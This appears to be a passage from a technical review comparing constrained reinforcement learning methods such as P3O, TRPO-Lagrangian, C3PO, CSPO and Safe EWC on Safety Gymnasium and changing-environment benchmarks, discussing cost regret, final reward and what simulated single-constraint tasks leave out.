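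P3O's results show most clearly that a policy can meet its cost limits early in training without losing much reward. On Ant, P3O had almost no cost regret and slightly higher reward than CPO and C-TRPO. Its low overall reward comes from the navigation tasks.

### Ending feasible after large violations

On Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian ended with a feasible cost of 20.8 but accumulated more cost regret than CPO and C-TRPO combined. Its multiplier rises during a violation until it pushes the cost back below the limit, so a run can end feasible while its cost regret includes all the earlier violations.

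The final cost also depends on where in an oscillation training stops. The interval around TRPO-Lagrangian's average final cost of 20.8 runs from about 11 to 39, so the average doesn't show that every seed ended within the cost limit. On Hopper, the method had a cost regret of 6,076 and then finished at a cost of 13.7 with a reward of 701, less than half of CPO's. A multiplier that rose during a long violation and had not yet come back down would likely produce this pattern, but the summary numbers aren't enough to confirm that explanation.

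### Does early feasibility raise the final reward?

In the C3PO paper, Milosevic and colleagues write that staying feasible from early in training seems to raise final reward. Some of the learning curves behind this claim are hand-picked, so the full results are a better test.

The Ant results in the C-TRPO paper don't support the claim in general, which would imply that methods with low cost regret tend to get more reward. Nine of the ten algorithms got rewards between 2,942 and 3,211, although their cost regret ranged from 11 to 3,161. The exception was PCPO, which got only 1,710 with the third-lowest regret. Early violations made little difference to the final reward in either direction, which fits the small value of the cost allowance in speed-limit tasks.

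The navigation results count against the claim. On PointGoal, the two algorithms with the lowest regret, P3O and PID Lagrangian, also had the lowest rewards. CUP had the highest regret, 11,716, and the highest reward, 22.4, though it ended far above the limit with a cost of 45.2. On RacecarCircle, TRPO-Lagrangian had the highest reward of all ten algorithms and ended within the cost limit, with more than three times C-TRPO's regret. These comparisons are between different algorithms, so something other than early feasibility could explain the differences.

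The table in the C3PO paper adds less evidence than its size suggests, because its results for CPO, P3O, PPO-Lagrangian and PID Lagrangian are the same as those in the C-TRPO paper. It also omits cost regret and TRPO-Lagrangian, the strongest method on RacecarCircle. The paper counts a method as the winner on a task if it earns the highest reward among methods with an average final cost below 25. By that rule, C3PO wins two of the eight tasks, Hopper and PointPush.

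Lagrangian methods achieved higher reward than C3PO in two of the other speed-limit tasks and still finished within the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian's reward was 23% higher on HalfCheetah (3,033 against 2,458), and PID Lagrangian's was 9% higher on Humanoid. Both methods' rewards were also about 5% higher on Ant, but their final costs were slightly above the limit.

C3PO earned higher rewards in navigation partly because it violated the cost limit. On PointGoal it earned 23.8, compared with 9.4 for PPO-Lagrangian, but its final cost was 37.9. On CarButton it earned 2.3 at a cost of 53.4, more than twice the limit. PID Lagrangian was the only method in the table to end below the limit there, and its reward was −1.2. PointPush is a weak test of how much a constraint reduces reward, because PPO earned only 0.9 there even without one. C3PO earned 4.5 on that task, so it learned something PPO didn't.

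The paper's closest thing to a controlled comparison is between C3PO and P3O on RacecarCircle. C3PO becomes P3O if its penalty starts at the cost limit instead of below it. C3PO earned a reward of 25.9 with a cost of 5.0, while P3O earned 0.9 with a cost of 13.1, so starting the penalty below the limit may help a great deal. But P3O used the settings from its own paper, while C3PO's penalty weight changed on a schedule during training. If that weight started low, C3PO was freer than P3O to violate the limit early on, and the result would count against that claim.

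The hysteresis ablation in the C-TRPO paper is a cleaner test. It compares C-TRPO with and without the rule that delays reward updates after a violation, keeping everything else the same across eight tasks and five seeds. The rule reduced violations and slightly lowered the reward.

### CSPO and a second set of results

*CSPO*, from a group in Luxembourg, provides independent runs of many of the same algorithms. Its own method keeps the Lagrange multiplier but adds a correction for infeasible policies. Let g be the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the limit, and ∇g its gradient with respect to the network's parameters. If cost changes linearly, the nearest point on the limit is at a distance of g/‖∇g‖. The method adds this penalty to the objective:

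(α/2) · max(0, g)² / ‖∇g‖²

A gradient step of size 1 on the penalty alone removes a fraction α of the violation. In the one-state example, the cost rises one for one with p, so with α = 0.3 such a step takes p from 0.40 to 0.355. If the cost rose twice as fast, the same reduction would need half the change in p. Dividing by ‖∇g‖² makes this adjustment.

The correction has the same effect as raising λ by αg/‖∇g‖² while the policy is over the cost limit. It therefore resembles the proportional term in PID control, except that its strength adapts to the slope of the cost. The penalty is zero at or below the limit, so it doesn't move the optimum.

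The experiments covered 12 algorithms and nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, again with 10 million steps, five seeds and a cost limit of 25. Among methods that met the limit, CSPO earned the highest reward in all four navigation tasks, but the margin was sometimes small. On PointGoal, it earned 23.8, compared with 23.1 for APPO, an augmented Lagrangian method. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS beat CSPO by 43%. CSPO used one α for navigation tasks and another for speed-limit tasks. A version that set α automatically was about as safe but didn't consistently earn more reward.

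The results for older algorithms are more relevant to how much reward a policy loses by staying within the cost limit. The table compares reward and cost on PointGoal in the two papers.

| Method | C-TRPO paper | *CSPO* |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9.4 at 22.5 | 21.8 at 22.0 |
| IPO | 6.6 at 25.6 | 23.4 at 27.5 |
| CPO | 20.4 at 28.2 | 22.6 at 26.9 |
| C-TRPO | 20.9 at 29.6 | 19.3 at 24.8 |
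| PID Lagrangian | 6.1 at 21.8 | 6.4 at 25.1 |

PPO-Lagrangian got more than twice the reward in the second paper at nearly the same cost, so its poor navigation results in the first are not a general weakness of Lagrangian methods. PID Lagrangian did badly in both. C-TRPO's cost was above the limit in the first paper and just below it in the second, and it was also just below when Milosevic and colleagues ran the method again for the C3PO paper. *CSPO* averages over the last 100 epochs, while the C-TRPO paper reports the final iterate. That could shift a cost by a few units but is unlikely to double a reward, so differences in code or tuning are the more probable cause.

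Averaging costs over 100 epochs also makes the policies in *CSPO* look steadier than they were. On Ant, policies trained with CSPO took an average of 5.2 epochs to become feasible again after crossing the limit, while those trained with PPO-Lagrangian took 14.0. Yet both methods spent about 122 epochs above the limit. Dividing that total by the recovery time suggests roughly 24 short violations for CSPO and nine long ones for PPO-Lagrangian. On PointGoal, CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian (3.1 epochs instead of 7.1) and spent fewer epochs above the limit (66 instead of 112).

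The paper doesn't report cost regret, and its measure of how often policies violate the limit ignores the first 30% of training, so its results can't show whether a method was safe early on. It does test making early training more cautious by starting with a higher multiplier. CSPO reached similar final rewards and costs with initial values from 0.001 to 0.05. With a value of 0.1, it was cautious at first and ended with a lower reward and a cost below the limit. PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive to the starting value. Like the hysteresis ablation, this experiment changes one setting within one algorithm, and again more caution did not raise the reward.

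### When the environment changes

All of these benchmarks keep the environment the same throughout training. A robot that loses a leg or has to learn a new job faces different transition probabilities, so a policy that was feasible before the change may exceed the cost limit immediately afterwards. The guarantees for trust-region and barrier methods rely on comparing two policies in the same environment, so they don't cover such a change.

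Coursey and colleagues tested this with three changing tasks and five seeds per method. In the first two, HalfCheetah and Ant lose and later regain legs, with one change every million steps, while the speed limit stays the same. In the third, a robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A mug of coffee stands in its way, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees.

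They compared existing methods with their own Safe EWC, which makes two changes to PPO. It subtracts five times the cost from the reward, and it discourages changes to network weights that mattered in earlier tasks. The second part, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds this penalty for each earlier task:

(k/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i* is the value of weight i at the end of the earlier task, F_i is an estimate of its importance to that task, and k sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the reward or success rate, followed by the average total cost per task.

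| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 / 7,368 | 3,282 / 9,181 | 89% / 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 / 496 | 2,709 / 886 | 85% / 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 / 831 | 2,676 / 1,010 | 12% / 55,758 |
| PID Lagrangian | 1,488 / 577 | 2,689 / 801 | 1% / 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 / 393 | 2,690 / 312 | 14% / 25,014 |

In the two speed-limit tasks, Safe EWC had the lowest cost and about the same reward as the other constrained methods. The trade-off was much harsher for the robot arm, where CPO was the only constrained method that usually completed the job, but at a far higher cost than Safe EWC or PID Lagrangian. The arm's costs also varied so much between runs and tasks that small differences in average cost mean little. PPO's standard deviation was more than twice its average.

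CPO's cost jumped when the arm switched from the tap to the button, even though the definition of cost had not changed. It jumped again when the button task returned, so the earlier practice had not protected the mug. CPO also forgot more of its task skills than the other methods. When HalfCheetah returned to an earlier condition, CPO lost 59% of the reward it had gained there, compared with 18% for Safe EWC and 24% for PID Lagrangian.

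With EWC but no cost term, PPO's total cost on HalfCheetah was 6,423. Adding the cost term reduced it to 393. Coursey and colleagues didn't test the cost term without EWC, so the experiments don't show that EWC kept costs low. A lower total than CPO's is also to be expected, because a fixed penalty of 5 per unit of cost pushes the policy towards zero cost, while CPO allows costs up to its limit.

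Another variant lowered the importance F_i of weights behind high-cost actions, so that later training could change them more easily and the network could forget unsafe behaviour. This reduced forgetting in the two speed-limit tasks, but HalfCheetah's total cost stayed at 6,294, so the change did little to make the robot safer.

A further ablation moved the cost term from the reward to the network's loss function. Every reported figure, including the standard deviations, matches the run without a cost term. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the term was too weak compared with the others, but it more likely had no effect, because a recorded cost is a fixed number and adding it to the loss doesn't change the gradient. An engineer who adds a penalty by hand can check for this mistake by confirming that the updates change with the penalty weight.

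### What simulated tasks with one constraint leave out

In every Safety Gymnasium comparison above, the learner has to meet a single cost limit. A real robot arm might have separate limits on collisions, motor temperature and energy use, and a recovery step aimed at one limit may break another. In theory, C-TRPO and C3PO both extend to several constraints, but these benchmarks don't test whether their recommended settings still work with more than one. Milosevic and colleagues describe the C3PO results as limited to small simulations with one constraint per task.

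The speed-limit tasks are also unusually easy to start within the cost limit. Coursey and colleagues point out that a poor policy usually doesn't violate the speed limit, because a robot that can't run well is slow. Training therefore tends to start from a feasible policy, which IPO needs and which lets C-TRPO skip an initial phase of recovery steps that only reduce cost. A drone that can't fly well crashes, so a method's low cost regret on Ant is weak evidence of how it would perform on a drone.

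A number of violations that is considered good in a simulator can be unacceptable elsewhere. On PointGoal, P3O had the lowest cost regret in the C-TRPO paper, at 1,215. With 20 episodes per update, that amounts to a total of about 24,000 units of cost above the limit. A physical robot running at 20 steps per second would also need nearly six days of continuous operation to complete ten million steps, not counting resets or repairs.

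A simulator also records every cost exactly. A real robot's sensors may miss a light collision, and a solver that relies on them would then treat a policy that exceeds the cost limit as safe.

The comparisons also cover a narrow range of algorithms. None includes LB-SGD or another method that uses confidence bounds to keep iterates feasible, so they can't show how much reward a method would lose on the same tasks by providing such a guarantee. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the documentation for the software library used in *CSPO*, lists other missing approaches, such as Sauté RL, which aims to satisfy the constraint almost surely instead of on average.
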